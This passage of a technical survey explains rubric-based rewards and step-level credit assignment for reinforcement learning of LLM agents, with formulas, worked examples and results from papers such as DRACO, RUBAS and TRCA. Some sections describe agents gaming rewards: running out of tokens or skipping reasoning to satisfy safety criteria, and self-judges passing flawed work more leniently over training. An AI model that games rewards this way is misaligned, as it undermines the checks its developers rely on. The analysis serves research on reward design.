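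The score *s*(τ) for a finished attempt τ is the usual weighted sum, applied to the record of the work instead of the final answer. The model gives each criterion a grade from 0 to 1, rather than a yes or no, for how well the whole attempt satisfies it.

Han and colleagues describe feedback on intermediate steps in their abstract, but their training reward is one score per completed attempt. They explain that their reward model learned from preferences between whole attempts, without manual labels for steps, so it is suited to scoring whole attempts. After training, they also use it on unfinished attempts to pick the most promising of several actions the agent proposes. This raised the share of issues resolved by their 30-billion-parameter agent from 63.5% to 71.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues validated by people.

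### A margin between passing and failing

The reward combines the score with the test result:

$$R(\tau)=\begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,s(\tau) & \text{if the tests fail}\\ \gamma+(1-\gamma)\,s(\tau) & \text{if the tests pass}\end{cases}$$

Here γ is a number between ½ and 1 that sets the margin, not the discount factor. A failed attempt can earn at most 1 − γ and a passing one earns at least γ, so every success outranks every failure. Han and colleagues do not report the value they used. The table shows how much the value of γ matters in a group with two successes and two failures.

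| Attempt | Rubric score | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, γ = 0.6 | Advantage, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy success | 0.9 | +1 | +1.27 | +1.06 |
| Untidy success | 0.3 | +1 | +0.59 | +0.93 |
| Promising failure | 0.8 | −1 | −0.54 | −0.92 |
| Aimless failure | 0.1 | −1 | −1.32 | −1.07 |

Correctness stays primary, as Han and colleagues conclude, in the ranking of individual attempts, but not in the ranking of plans. Both lines of the formula amount to γ times the test result plus (1 − γ) times the rubric score, so an agent can make up for a lower success rate with a higher rubric score. In the earlier bug-fixing example, plan A meets all three milestones and succeeds 40% of the time, while plan B meets one and succeeds 60% of the time. With γ at 0.6, the expected reward is 0.64 for plan A and 0.49 for plan B. Plan B has the higher expected reward only when γ exceeds 0.77, which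 is the same condition as keeping the total milestone weight below 0.3.

When every attempt in a group has the same test result, γ has no effect, because the rewards are a rescaled copy of the rubric scores and GRPO's normalization removes the rescaling. The advantages then depend only on the rubric scores, which is useful when all the attempts failed. But when all of them passed, the less tidy successes get negative advantages, so training makes those working repairs less likely.

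Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, avoid this. They train only on groups with both successes and failures, and their judge ranks only the successes. It inspects all the attempts together, can run code to check suspected problems, and looks for well-targeted changes without side effects. With two successes and two failures, each success starts with an advantage of +0.5, because this version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. If the judge halves the weight of the weaker success, the advantages become 0.5 and 0.25. The program then scales them to 0.67 and 0.33 to restore their original sum. In their experiments, attempts quickly grew longer and results were unstable when the weights were lowered without restoring the sum.

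Grading the whole trajectory is slow. Dong and colleagues report that an early version with Claude Opus 5 as judge took about 2,000 seconds per group, and that their fine-tuned judge takes about 600.

### What the rubric added to the tests

Han and colleagues measured what the rubric contributes by training two agents from the same starting checkpoint, one with test results alone and one with the combined reward. They repeated the comparison for two model sizes on SWE-bench Verified.

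| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Tests only | Tests and rubric | Tokens per issue, tests only | Tokens per issue, with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% | 29,800 | 26,800 |
| 30 billion parameters | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% | 30,600 | 27,600 |

The small model got worse when it trained on test results alone, but with the rubric it gained 1.1 points over its starting point. Improving the demonstrations in the earlier fine-tuning stage had raised its score by 4.2 points. The rubric's advantage over tests alone was 2.7 points for the small model and 2.4 for the larger one, or 12 to 14 more repairs out of 500. Each percentage has a sampling error of about two points, so the agreement between the two models is more persuasive than either gain. The saving in tokens is less surprising, because the rubric can directly reward staying within a step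 budget. The comparison does not show whether the benefit came from ranking failures or from ranking successes.

### Using the rubric to choose training data

A trajectory rubric can also shape learning without serving as a reward. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to select the attempts for fine-tuning a software agent. The judge is a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment before giving a verdict. It applies four equally weighted, human-written criteria: following a sound workflow, gaining useful information, planning from what the agent already knows, and avoiding errors and loops.

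In one version, the agent proposes three or five actions at each step, and the judge selects one before seeing their results. In the other, the agent produces three continuations of five or seven steps each, and the judge compares them in pairs after seeing their results. The chosen actions or continuations form an attempt, which enters the training data only if it passes the tests.

Huang and colleagues' 36-billion-parameter model resolved 28.0% of SWE-bench Verified before fine-tuning and 36.6% after it was fine-tuned on attempts selected by tests alone. Choosing among three actions at each step raised this to 39.3%, and choosing among five raised it to 42.6%. Choosing among three longer continuations gave 40.2% or 40.5%, depending on their length. Huang and colleagues suggest that longer pieces differ more and are therefore easier to rank. That would support SWE-TRACE's decision to score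 whole attempts, although the gain over choosing among three single actions was only about one point, or five or six issues.

The judge in these experiments is also given the correct patch, which shows where the repair belongs, so it can steer the agent towards the right file. The tests-only baseline gets no such help, so some of the gain may come from the patch and not from the criteria. In a further experiment, the agent started with a resolve rate of 48.0%, above the judge model's own 43%. Fine-tuning on attempts selected by tests alone lowered the agent's rate to 46.8%, while adding the rubric raised it to 50.6%. Access to the patch may also explain how a weaker model could guide a stronger one in this experiment.

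*ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026) has a language model write a new rubric for each type of task, by default with five dimensions and five described levels per dimension. A judge scores every step on every dimension and gives a confidence between 0 and 1 that reflects how relevant the step is to that dimension. The program averages the scores over the steps, then over the dimensions, and ranks whole attempts by the result. Although the judge grades each step, training uses only this ranking.

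Ding adds a filter that requires a minimum score on every dimension. It works like the gate on essential criteria, but it selects which attempts become training examples. In Ding's example, the filter rejects an attempt that scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning, although its overall score of 3.8 is above the threshold of 3.5.

On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, the filtered scores correlated at 0.79 with expert rankings, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4 judging without a rubric. Ding then built pairs of better and worse attempts and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them with DPO, a method that learns directly from such preferences. The model's success rate rose from 12.3% to 27.8%. With the default weighted average and no filter, it rose only to 24.3%, and with pairs from Prometheus, an existing judge model, to 21.0%. When the filtered scores were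 used as a reward for PPO, the success rate reached 30.2% after 5,000 training steps, 6.6 points higher than with Prometheus.

The default formula for averaging over steps has an odd property, however. It multiplies each step's score by its confidence but does not divide by the total confidence:

$$\bar s_j=\frac{\sum_k v_k\,c_{k,j}\,s_{k,j}}{\sum_k v_k}$$

Here *s* is the score of step *k* on dimension *j*, *c* is the confidence, and *v*ₖ is a weight that can favor later steps. Suppose an agent makes one perfect tool call, which scores 5 with full confidence, and then takes a step of pure reasoning, which is irrelevant to tool use and gets zero confidence. With equal weights, its average for tool use is 2.5 instead of 5. As printed, the formula penalizes an agent for steps that are irrelevant to a dimension, and long attempts contain many such steps.

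### Checking that good conduct is useful

High marks for conduct do not guarantee that the conduct helps. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, test this directly by splitting the work between two models. A planner, which is the policy, writes out its reasoning. An executor, whose parameters stay fixed, reads this plan and writes the final code or answer for a verifier to check. The planner's reward is

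$$R=0.5\,V+0.5\,q\,u$$

where *V* is the verifier's result, *q* is a rubric score for the plan from 0 to 1, and *u* is the uplift, the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without one. The training program estimates each rate from three runs.

Suppose the executor solves a problem in one of three runs without a plan and in every run with one. The uplift is 0.67, and a plan with a rubric score of 0.9 earns 0.80. If the executor still succeeds in only one of three runs with the plan, the uplift is zero and the rubric score earns nothing. If the plan makes every run fail, a higher rubric score increases the penalty, so the well-written plan with a score of 0.9 receives −0.15, while a badly written plan with a score of 0.3 would receive only −0.05.

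Han, Shi and colleagues obtained the rubric scores from a reward model they trained on 6,000 mathematics and programming problems. For each problem, they took sound reasoning and had a language model insert local errors, such as a missing edge case, into several copies of it. A judge scored all the versions on five dimensions, and the reward model learned to reproduce these scores and to rank the sound version first.

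With Qwen2.5-7B as planner, the average over four programming benchmarks was 52.28% with verifier reward alone and 54.89% with the full reward. When the rubric score counted without the uplift, the average was 51.55%, so rewarding good-looking plans brought no benefit by itself. The evidence that it did harm is weaker, because the drop from verifier reward alone was only 0.73 points, and the full method's result fell by more than twice that, 1.7 points, when each uplift estimate used five runs instead of three.

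The experiments also don't isolate the rubric's contribution, because they include no version with the verifier and the uplift but without the rubric. All plans in a GRPO group address the same problem, so they have the same true success rate without a plan. Their uplifts therefore differ only in how often the executor succeeds with each plan. That success rate measures the outcome more reliably than a single run does, and part of the 2.6-point gain may come from this added reliability.

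### Penalties that block shortcuts

A rubric also needs protection against attempts that meet its criteria by avoiding the work. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains tool-using agents to be safe without becoming useless. Its criteria cover the choice of tools, the arguments the agent passes to them, the final reply and helpfulness. Programs check nearly all of these criteria, for example by searching the arguments for a password, and a judge model is needed only to decide whether the agent refused. Each dimension scores 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the weighted share of its criteria met, so scores run from −1 to 1.

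One of the two penalties outside the rubric applies to an attempt that hits the token limit before finishing, which gets a fixed −0.5 in place of its rubric score. Loye and colleagues introduced this penalty because the rubric cannot reliably grade an incomplete attempt. It also keeps an agent from earning credit on safety criteria by rambling until it runs out of tokens. Many of these criteria are prohibitions, and such an agent may never call a forbidden tool or write a forbidden reply.

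The other penalty subtracts 0.6 when an attempt has an empty reasoning trace, the text in which the model reasons before it replies. Loye and colleagues added it to stop the policy from skipping its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety constraints. An attempt that meets every criterion without any reasoning scores 0.4, the same as a reasoned attempt that meets 70% of them. The rule requires only that the trace contain some text, so a perfunctory sentence would satisfy it, but grading the reasoning more closely also has risks.

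The size of the penalty for unfinished work also matters. A finished attempt with reasoning scores below −0.5 if it meets less than a quarter of the weighted criteria, so an agent doing this badly would score higher by running out of tokens than by finishing. Setting the penalty below the lowest possible score for a finished attempt would remove this incentive.

On Qwen3-8B, training with the full reward lowered the average risk score over four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%. A simpler reward, based on whether the agent refused and which tools it called, lowered it to 24.2%. The ability to call tools correctly fell from 83.7% to 79.5% with the full reward and to 80.8% with the simpler one. On Qwen3-14B, the difference in risk score was much smaller, with 24.8% for the full reward and 26.4% for the simpler one. Loye and colleagues also removed each dimension in turn. Without the criteria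 for the final reply, the safety score fell by 12 points. Without those for tool arguments, it rose by 6.2 points while tool-calling ability fell by 3.8, so including one dimension can limit gains in another. They varied the dimensions and their weights but not the two penalties, so the case for the penalties rests on the reasoning behind them.

### One number for the whole attempt

Loye and colleagues limit their agents to four turns, so a single score covers few decisions. SWE-TRACE's agents take nearly 70 steps per issue, and Dong and colleagues give every token the model writes the same advantage in attempts that often exceed 100 turns. A better score for the whole attempt would still apply equally to every step. In the group of four failures, attempt 4's advantage of +1.34 also reinforces the wrong edit that made it fail. Methods such as *DRACO* (2026) trace the judge's verdicts to particular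 steps and give each step its own advantage.

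## How does DRACO send credit to the steps that earned it?

*DRACO*, by Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM Research, keeps one score for the whole attempt. The judge identifies the steps behind each verdict, and a formula then divides the attempt's advantage unequally among the steps. This requires no additional trained model and no call to the judge at every step.

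DRACO is meant for tasks that have no verifier. Gandhi and colleagues tested it on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps that an agent operates by writing Python code. AppWorld includes unit tests, but DRACO uses them only to evaluate the trained agent. A step is one block of code and the reasoning before it.

### From criteria to cited steps

GPT-5.4 does all the judging in the main experiments. It first proposes up to 15 criteria from the task's instructions. It then reads each of the six attempts in the group and proposes up to ten more criteria for each, targeting what that attempt got wrong. Finally, it merges the proposals into one list of at most 24 criteria, which applies to all six attempts. In one task, the agent must follow every artist whose indie songs appear in the user's playlists. The criteria for this task include whether the agent removed duplicate artists and used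 only the user's own playlists.

The judge marks each criterion as passed, failed or not applicable. The training program discards any criterion that no attempt failed. If an attempt passes *p* of the remaining criteria and fails *f*, its reward is

$$R=\frac{p-f}{p+f}$$

The score is the share of applicable criteria that an attempt passes, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. It leaves out criteria that do not apply, so an attempt that never hits an error, for example, gets no credit for recovering from errors.

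In a separate call, the judge names the steps responsible for each verdict. Its instructions define a responsible step as one whose removal or alteration would have changed the verdict. The judge must cite at least one step for every pass or fail, even when the fault is an omission. For example, if the agent never checked the second page of a list, the judge must cite the step where the agent should have checked it.

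### Dividing one advantage among the steps

The quality of step *j* is the share of passes among the criteria that cite it:

$$Q_j=\frac{p_j}{p_j+f_j}$$

A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. The program then turns quality into a weight, which depends on whether the attempt did better or worse than its group. If the attempt's advantage *A* is zero or positive, the weight *w*ⱼ is *Q*ⱼ, so good steps get more of the reinforcement. If *A* is negative, the weight is 1 − *Q*ⱼ, so bad steps get more of the suppression. Every token in step *j* receives the advantage

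$$a_j=A\cdot\frac{N\,w_j}{n_j\sum_k w_k}$$

where *n*ⱼ is the number of tokens in the step and *N* is the number in all the steps together.

In this example, an attempt has three steps of 100, 200 and 100 tokens, with qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. The table gives the advantage of each token when the whole attempt has an advantage of +1 and when it has −1. Each step's total is its advantage per token multiplied by its number of tokens.

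| Step | Tokens | Quality | Per token, *A* = +1 | Step total | Per token, *A* = −1 | Step total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | +2.67 | +267 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.5 | +0.67 | +133 | −0.67 | −133 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.67 | −267 |

The step totals add up to +400 and −400, exactly as if every token had received +1 or −1. (As the two-step example of the bug-fixing agent showed, a conserved sum does not ensure that learning moves in the right direction.)

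In the losing attempt, the program neither penalizes nor rewards step 1, although the step passed every criterion that cites it. In the winning attempt, the program doesn't penalize step 3. Gandhi and colleagues chose this rule so that a mistake in citing steps can never turn reinforcement into suppression or the reverse. *AgentEvolver* (2025) instead uses a language model to label each step good or bad. The label is worth +1 or −1 before the program normalizes it and combines it with a reward for the outcome. A good step can therefore earn positive credit in a failed attempt, but a wrong label can also count directly against a good step.

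DRACO's rule can reinforce good steps even in an attempt that fails most of its criteria, because an attempt wins or loses relative to its group. Gandhi and colleagues trace one logged attempt that passed two of its five criteria and received a reward of −0.2. The other attempts in the group did worse on average, so its better steps were still reinforced.

The same attempt shows that a step's quality can rest on very little evidence. One broad criterion, which the attempt passed, cited the first six of its seven steps. No other criterion cited steps 1 and 2, so they got a quality of 1. Two failed criteria also cited step 4, and two cited step 6, which lowered the quality of both to one third. Steps 1 and 2 therefore each received three times as much total credit as step 4 or step 6, based on a single verdict. This is typical, as the median number of criteria citing a step was one, and most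 cited steps therefore had a quality of either 0 or 1.

Step credit also detects only the faults that the criteria describe. In the earlier group of four failed repairs, attempt 4 contained the wrong fix but failed only the criterion about re-running the tests. Suppose it has four steps of equal length: reproducing the bug, opening the file, editing the function and submitting. The judge blames the last step for the tests not being re-run. The wrong edit passes the only criterion that cites it, so its advantage rises from +1.34 to +1.79. A criterion about the fix itself, such as whether the new code handles the input that caused the bug, would lower the edit's quality to 0.5. This is why it helps to read the attempts before writing the criteria.

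### The effect of step length

The formula also changes how step length affects learning. Under ordinary GRPO, a 200-token step has twice the total influence of a 100-token step, whereas DRACO gives steps of equal quality the same total influence whatever their length. If all three steps in the table had a quality of 1 and the attempt had an advantage of +1, each token would get +1.33 in the first step, +0.67 in the second and +1.33 in the third.

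Gandhi and colleagues want this so that a step cannot gain influence by being wordy. In one appendix they say the update after unanimous verdicts is exactly ordinary GRPO, but their derivation gives the unequal numbers above. The program falls back to a uniform advantage only when every weight is zero, as in a winning attempt whose cited steps all failed, or when the judge cites no steps.

Very short steps can get large advantages. In an attempt of 4,000 tokens, a ten-token step with a tenth of the total weight gets 40 times the attempt's advantage on every token. The published settings limit the size of the whole gradient but include no limit on the advantage of one token. Credit also depends on how the attempt is divided into steps. In the winning attempt above, step 1 gets 67% of the credit. If the agent had done the same work in two blocks of code, each with a quality of 1, the two blocks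 together would have received 80%.

None of the experiments separates this effect of length from the effect of the judge's citations. Training with the same formula, but with every step's quality set to the same value, would separate the two.

### Results on AppWorld

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 AppWorld tasks for 100 training steps, with 16 tasks per step and six attempts at each. They tested it on 168 other tasks and measured the share it completed according to the unit tests. To avoid picking a lucky checkpoint, they averaged the results from the last three checkpoints scheduled for evaluation, with three runs of each.

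The untrained model completed 69.4% of the tasks. After training, the model completed 74.0% with random rewards, 80.0% with the unit tests as the reward, and 85.3% with DRACO. The random rewards are a control, since some models have improved under rewards that carry no information. The untrained model's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so the 4.6-point gain from random rewards may be noise. DRACO's 15.9-point gain is much harder to explain as noise.

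DRACO beat the unit-test reward without seeing the tests, but this is weak evidence about step credit. The tests gave one pass or fail per attempt, while the rubric gave the agent detailed feedback from a stronger model, and a fixed rubric without step credit already reached 81.1%. SALT is a closer comparison because it also divides credit among steps but uses the test results. On the older Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which completed 35.7% of the tasks untrained, SALT's published result is 66.2%, and DRACO reached 62.9%. A developer with a good verifier would therefore still have reason to use it.

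To find out what step credit contributes, Gandhi and colleagues trained four versions of the agent, one for each combination of using or omitting step credit and new criteria for each group. They also tested these versions on 417 harder tasks, which include apps and combinations of apps that were absent from training. The "all three" columns count only the tasks that the agent completed in all three runs.

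| Training | Normal tasks, average | Normal tasks, all three | Harder tasks, average | Harder tasks, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4% | 47.6% | 49.7% | 31.7% |
| Unit tests | 80.0% | 63.3% | 59.9% | 40.4% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% | 64.7% | 60.5% | 45.6% |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9% | 65.5% | 59.4% | 41.9% |
| New criteria | 82.1% | 66.3% | 59.3% | 42.5% |
| New criteria, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3% | 72.8% | 61.5% | 43.9% |

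On the normal tasks, step credit with the fixed rubric added 0.8 points, new criteria alone added 1.0, and the two together added 4.2. The untrained agent could already solve most of these tasks sometimes, and training with both made it solve them consistently. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose by 25.2 points over the untrained model, while the share completed at least once rose by only 3.9.

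The evidence for DRACO is weaker on the harder tasks. It has the best average by one point, but the fixed rubric without step credit was the most reliable, with 45.6% of tasks completed in all three runs against DRACO's 43.9%. That fixed rubric also did better on scenarios (sets of related tasks that the agent must complete in full), averaging 42.4% to DRACO's 40.7%. Adding step credit lowered the share of tasks completed in all three runs by 3.7 points with the fixed rubric but raised it by 1.4 points with new criteria. An agent that will meet unfamiliar apps may gain little from the more elaborate method.

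The differences on the normal tasks are also small. Adding step credit to the new criteria gained 3.2 points, or about five tasks out of 168. Gandhi and colleagues trained each version once and acknowledge that they did not measure how results vary between training runs. The standard deviations for the three other rubric versions, between 1.4 and 2.3 points, only measure the spread between checkpoints 90, 95 and 100 of the same run, which share most of their training. The advantage of the combination is plausible, but someone would need to repeat the training to confirm it.

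Like the average, some of the other results favor step credit. Early in training, many attempts ended because the agent ran out of tokens or turns. With new criteria but no step credit, the share of attempts that ended with a submitted answer fluctuated for the first 30 training steps and sometimes fell below 30%. With step credit, submission became routine within about 40 training steps. The agent trained with step credit also took fewer turns on the normal tasks, averaging 14.7 compared with 16.4 without step credit and 18.7 before training.

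DRACO also improved an agent outside AppWorld. On τ-bench's banking tasks, where the agent serves a simulated customer, the success rate rose from 15.8% to 20.4% without further training. Most of this gain came from rubric training in general, since the fixed rubric without step credit reached 19.4%.

### Why the fixed rubric left little to divide

GPT-5.4 wrote the fixed rubric before training, based on 720 attempts by the untrained model. The rubric's 21 criteria have to suit all 90 tasks, so they cover general habits such as keeping passwords out of printed output, fetching every page of a list and stopping once the task is complete. Within about 25 training steps, the agent met roughly 95% of the criteria, and it stayed at that level.

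Step credit can distinguish between the steps of an attempt only if the verdicts on that attempt are mixed. With the fixed rubric, 23.6% of attempts had no mixed verdicts during the first ten training steps, and 91.9% had none during the last 25. In some of these cases, no criterion was left after the program discarded those that no attempt failed, so there was also no advantage to divide among the steps. Because the verdicts usually didn't distinguish between steps, the small benefit of step credit with the fixed rubric is weak evidence that general criteria assign credit to the wrong steps.

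The criteria written for each group stayed difficult. Under DRACO, 26.7% of the judge's applicable verdicts were fails, compared with 5.5% under the fixed rubric. Of DRACO's 6,245 distinct criteria, 84.4% were each used for only one task. Even so, in 48.1% of DRACO's attempts across training, the verdicts gave no basis for crediting some steps more than others. That share rose to 56.5% in the last 25 training steps.

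The new criteria did not make the agent worse at meeting the old ones. When Gandhi and colleagues scored DRACO's attempts against the fixed rubric, which was not used in its training, the agent met 91.3% of the criteria. Other methods more directly address the larger question of how a changing rubric affects learning, apart from step credit.

### A cheaper judge

Using GPT-5.4 as the judge cost $1,607 for 100 training steps, because each group of six attempts needs about 20 calls. Gandhi and colleagues also let the policy judge itself, which cost $316. The policy reasoned before judging and graded each attempt three times, and a criterion counted as passed only if it passed all three times. The resulting agent completed 81.1% of the normal tasks, slightly more than the agent trained on unit tests, and had the best τ-bench result of any version, at 21.1%. But it completed only 36.9% of the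 harder tasks in all three runs, compared with 43.9% for DRACO.

Gandhi and colleagues tested where a self-judge goes wrong by sending the original judging prompts to the policy as it stood at each point in training. In this simplified setup, the policy graded once, without reasoning first. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 89.4% of 60,689 verdicts, though a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 72.0%. Nearly all the errors were lenient: the policy passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed and failed only 1.3% of those it had passed. The policy's false-pass rate rose from 22.1% in the first quarter of training to 34.9% in the last.

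Gandhi and colleagues consider leniency the safer kind of error, because it mostly narrows the differences between attempts without reversing their order. Leniency does more damage to step credit. If only one criterion cites a faulty step, a false pass on that criterion raises the step's quality from 0 to 1. If the attempt wins, training then reinforces the mistake when it should have left it alone. If the attempt loses, training penalizes other steps instead of the faulty one.

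The policy was worse at writing the rubric than at applying it. Its proposals covered 21% of GPT-5.4's criteria. Some disagreement is normal, since GPT-5.4's own lists for two attempts at the same task overlapped by 43%, but the policy's disagreement was larger. When merging the proposals, the policy kept 15.3 criteria per group, compared with GPT-5.4's 6.3, and most of the extra criteria were ones that every attempt passed. These results suggest having a strong model write the criteria and the policy apply them, though Gandhi and colleagues did not train a policy this way.

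### Does the credit reach the right steps?

Gandhi and colleagues concede that the final scores cannot show whether the judge credits the right steps. An agent can improve even if the judge credits the wrong steps, or fail to improve even if it credits the right ones. They did not compare the judge's citations or verdicts with those of human experts.

Research on failure attribution, in which a model reads the record of a failed attempt and names the step that caused the failure, gives reason for doubt. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found the right step in 50.8% of short records (nine steps on average). In long records (29 steps on average), they found it in 25.0% and 35.7% of cases, respectively. The long set is small (the percentages imply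 28 records), so the difference between the two models means little. The drop from short to long records is more worrying, because most AppWorld attempts fall between these lengths.

DRACO's judge has an easier task in some respects, so its accuracy could be much higher than 50%. It is given the failed criterion and a written justification for the verdict, and it can cite several steps, whereas the models in these tests had to find the single earliest mistake behind a wrong answer. A failed criterion such as "used only the user's own playlists" nearly identifies the faulty line of code. Broad criteria and omissions give less indication of where the failure occurred.

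Better methods may also locate errors more accurately with the same models. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier found the faulty step in 47.6% of the short records, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. The model's activations apparently contain information about the error's location that is missing from its answers.

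A good score on such a test doesn't prove that a judge can diagnose the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 attempts at a text game, each with 30 steps and one deliberately inserted error. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the error in 56% to 59% of the attempts. A simple word classifier that looked at each step in isolation found it every time, because inserting the error had left traces in the wording. Small models trained on the same labels scored nearly 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the steps after the error. These models had learned to find the point where the agent's reasoning stopped. Anyone who trains a cheap judge to cite steps for DRACO would need to check for such shortcuts.

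The untrained judges avoided that shortcut, but they relied heavily on what the agent wrote about its own actions. Their accuracy fell by 42 to 46 points without the agent's reasoning. If an agent's reasoning becomes shorter or less candid during training, the judge's citations could get worse even if the judge stays the same.

The step that carries out a mistake is also often not the one that made it likely. In an example from Shah (2026), an agent issues a refund it should have denied, but an earlier step may have decided on the refund. Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* changes a step, reruns the attempt from there several times, and measures how often the outcome changes. DRACO's judge is instructed to consider whether a different step would have altered the verdict, so it has to predict the result of this experiment without running it. In a simulation where two steps jointly caused the outcome,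 Shah's method gave them credit of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third, irrelevant step almost none. Rerunning attempts for every step of every trajectory would take a lot of compute, but a sample would be enough to measure how often the judge's citations are right.

One experiment suggests that breaking up the uniform advantage with an inaccurate rule can be worse than leaving it uniform. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) added a crude step rule to GRPO on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The rule scored a step 0 if it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result, and 1 otherwise. It helped at first, but after 60 rounds of training the validation success rate was 11.7%, compared with 32.0% for ordinary GRPO. Each figure comes from one run, though the gap is large.

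The same paper describes a subtler failure on WebShop, a simulated online shop. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases score badly and its searches score well. When the program compared all steps with one common average, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. DRACO also compares steps of all types together. If steps that change something or submit an answer attract more failed criteria than steps that read documentation, DRACO would reinforce them less in winning attempts and suppress them more in losing ones. The high rate of submitted answers on AppWorld suggests that this did not happen to submissions there.

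A direct test would shuffle the judge's citations among the steps of each attempt and leave the rest of DRACO unchanged, including the reward, the criteria, the formula and its effect on step length. If the agent still reached 85%, it would have mattered little which steps the judge cited.

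## Can criteria be scored step by step or stage by stage?

DRACO determines which steps earned an attempt's score after the attempt ends. Other methods attach criteria to points in the task beforehand, so each step or stage has its own reward. The policy can then learn even from a group in which every attempt fails, but the developer has to choose these points in advance and needs a grader for each one.

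### Grading each step with a program

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, do this without a judge during training. They first showed that outcome reward gives a weak agent little to learn from. Early in the training of Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld and WebShop, 96.5% of attempts failed, and 85.6% of groups contained no successes. Yet human annotators and GPT-4o found a useful signal in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts. That figure is generous, because an action counted as useful as long as the environment accepted it.

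TRCA grades state transitions, each made up of the situation before an action, the action and the situation after it. Its rubric has three kinds of item. An action meets an evidence item when it reveals something relevant, such as where a pencil is. It meets an execution item when it completes a required operation or subgoal, such as picking the pencil up. Invalidity items cover actions that are malformed, impossible or without effect, and these actions reduce the agent's reward.

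GPT-5.6 Sol writes 15 items for each benchmark, five of each kind, in one call before training. Each item is a true-or-false test with blanks. For a task such as finding two pencils and putting them in a drawer, a parser fills the blanks with the object, the quantity and the destination. During training, another program extracts facts from the environment's response, such as the agent's location and what it is holding, and checks them against the items. An item counts as unmet if the facts are not enough to decide whether it is true.

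Two rewards come out of these checks. The foundational reward pays for every evidence or execution item that the step meets and deducts for every invalidity item. The breakthrough reward pays only the first time an attempt meets an evidence or execution item. TRCA mixes them:

$$r_t=(1-\lambda)\,r_t^{F}+\lambda\,r_t^{B}$$

Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.8. Each kind of item has a fixed budget, which its items share equally. With budgets of 1, chosen here for illustration, each item is worth 0.2, and some steps of the pencil task would earn the following:

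| Step | Items met | Foundational | Breakthrough | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the desk and sees a pencil | One evidence, one execution, both new | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Takes the pencil | One execution, new | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Walks to a relevant place again | One execution, already met | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gives an impossible command | One invalidity | −0.20 | 0 | −0.04 |

An agent that walked back and forth between the desk and the drawer would keep earning 0.04 per trip, but it would earn far more by finding the second pencil. The breakthrough reward is the rise in a potential, but it counts as a kept bonus because the agent never has to give it back. Zhang and colleagues do not claim policy invariance.

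To combine step credit with the final reward, the program computes each step's return, which is the discounted sum of the step rewards from that point on plus the outcome. It then compares this return with those of other steps in the group that agents took in a similar situation, for instance with the same objects in hand at the same stage of the task. The step's advantage is

$$A_{i,t}=A^{E}_i+A^{S}_{i,t}$$

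where *A*ᴱ is the usual GRPO advantage of the attempt's outcome and *A*ˢ is the step's normalized return. When all the attempts fail, *A*ᴱ is zero and *A*ˢ does the teaching. Suppose two agents have each placed one pencil. One goes to the side table, finds the second pencil and ends with a return of 0.8 from that step, while the other goes to the bed and ends with 0.1. Their step advantages are +1 and −1. If no other attempt reached a similar situation, *A*ˢ is zero.

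### What the step items add

The closest comparison is with GiGPO, an earlier method that also compares steps taken in the same situation but rewards only the outcome. GraphGPO adds a graph of the attempts, which lets it credit steps by how they connect to successful endings. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 7B model |
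|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GraphGPO | 91.7% | 75.5% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| TRCA | 92.0% | 78.4% | 94.5% | 83.8% |

TRCA beats GiGPO by 4 to 5 points on ALFWorld and by 11 to 13 on WebShop, which is good evidence that the items carry information the outcome lacks. Its lead over GraphGPO on ALFWorld is smaller than the variation between runs. On seven question-answering datasets where the agent can search, it beats the best rival by 1.9 points with a 3-billion-parameter model and by 1.1 points with a 7-billion-parameter model.

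Zhang and colleagues designed the method for early training, where the differences are larger. After 1,920 attempts, the small model solved 34.6% of the ALFWorld tasks that involve two objects, compared with 11.5% with GRPO. It solved 69.2% after 3,840 attempts, while with GRPO it solved 46.7% after 6,400. On tasks that involve cooling an object, it solved 24.0% after 1,920 attempts, compared with 15.0% with GRPO. These subsets seem to be small, since 34.6% and 11.5% match 9 and 3 successes out of 26. Because the comparison is with GRPO rather than GiGPO, some of the early lead may come from comparing steps in similar situations rather than from the items.

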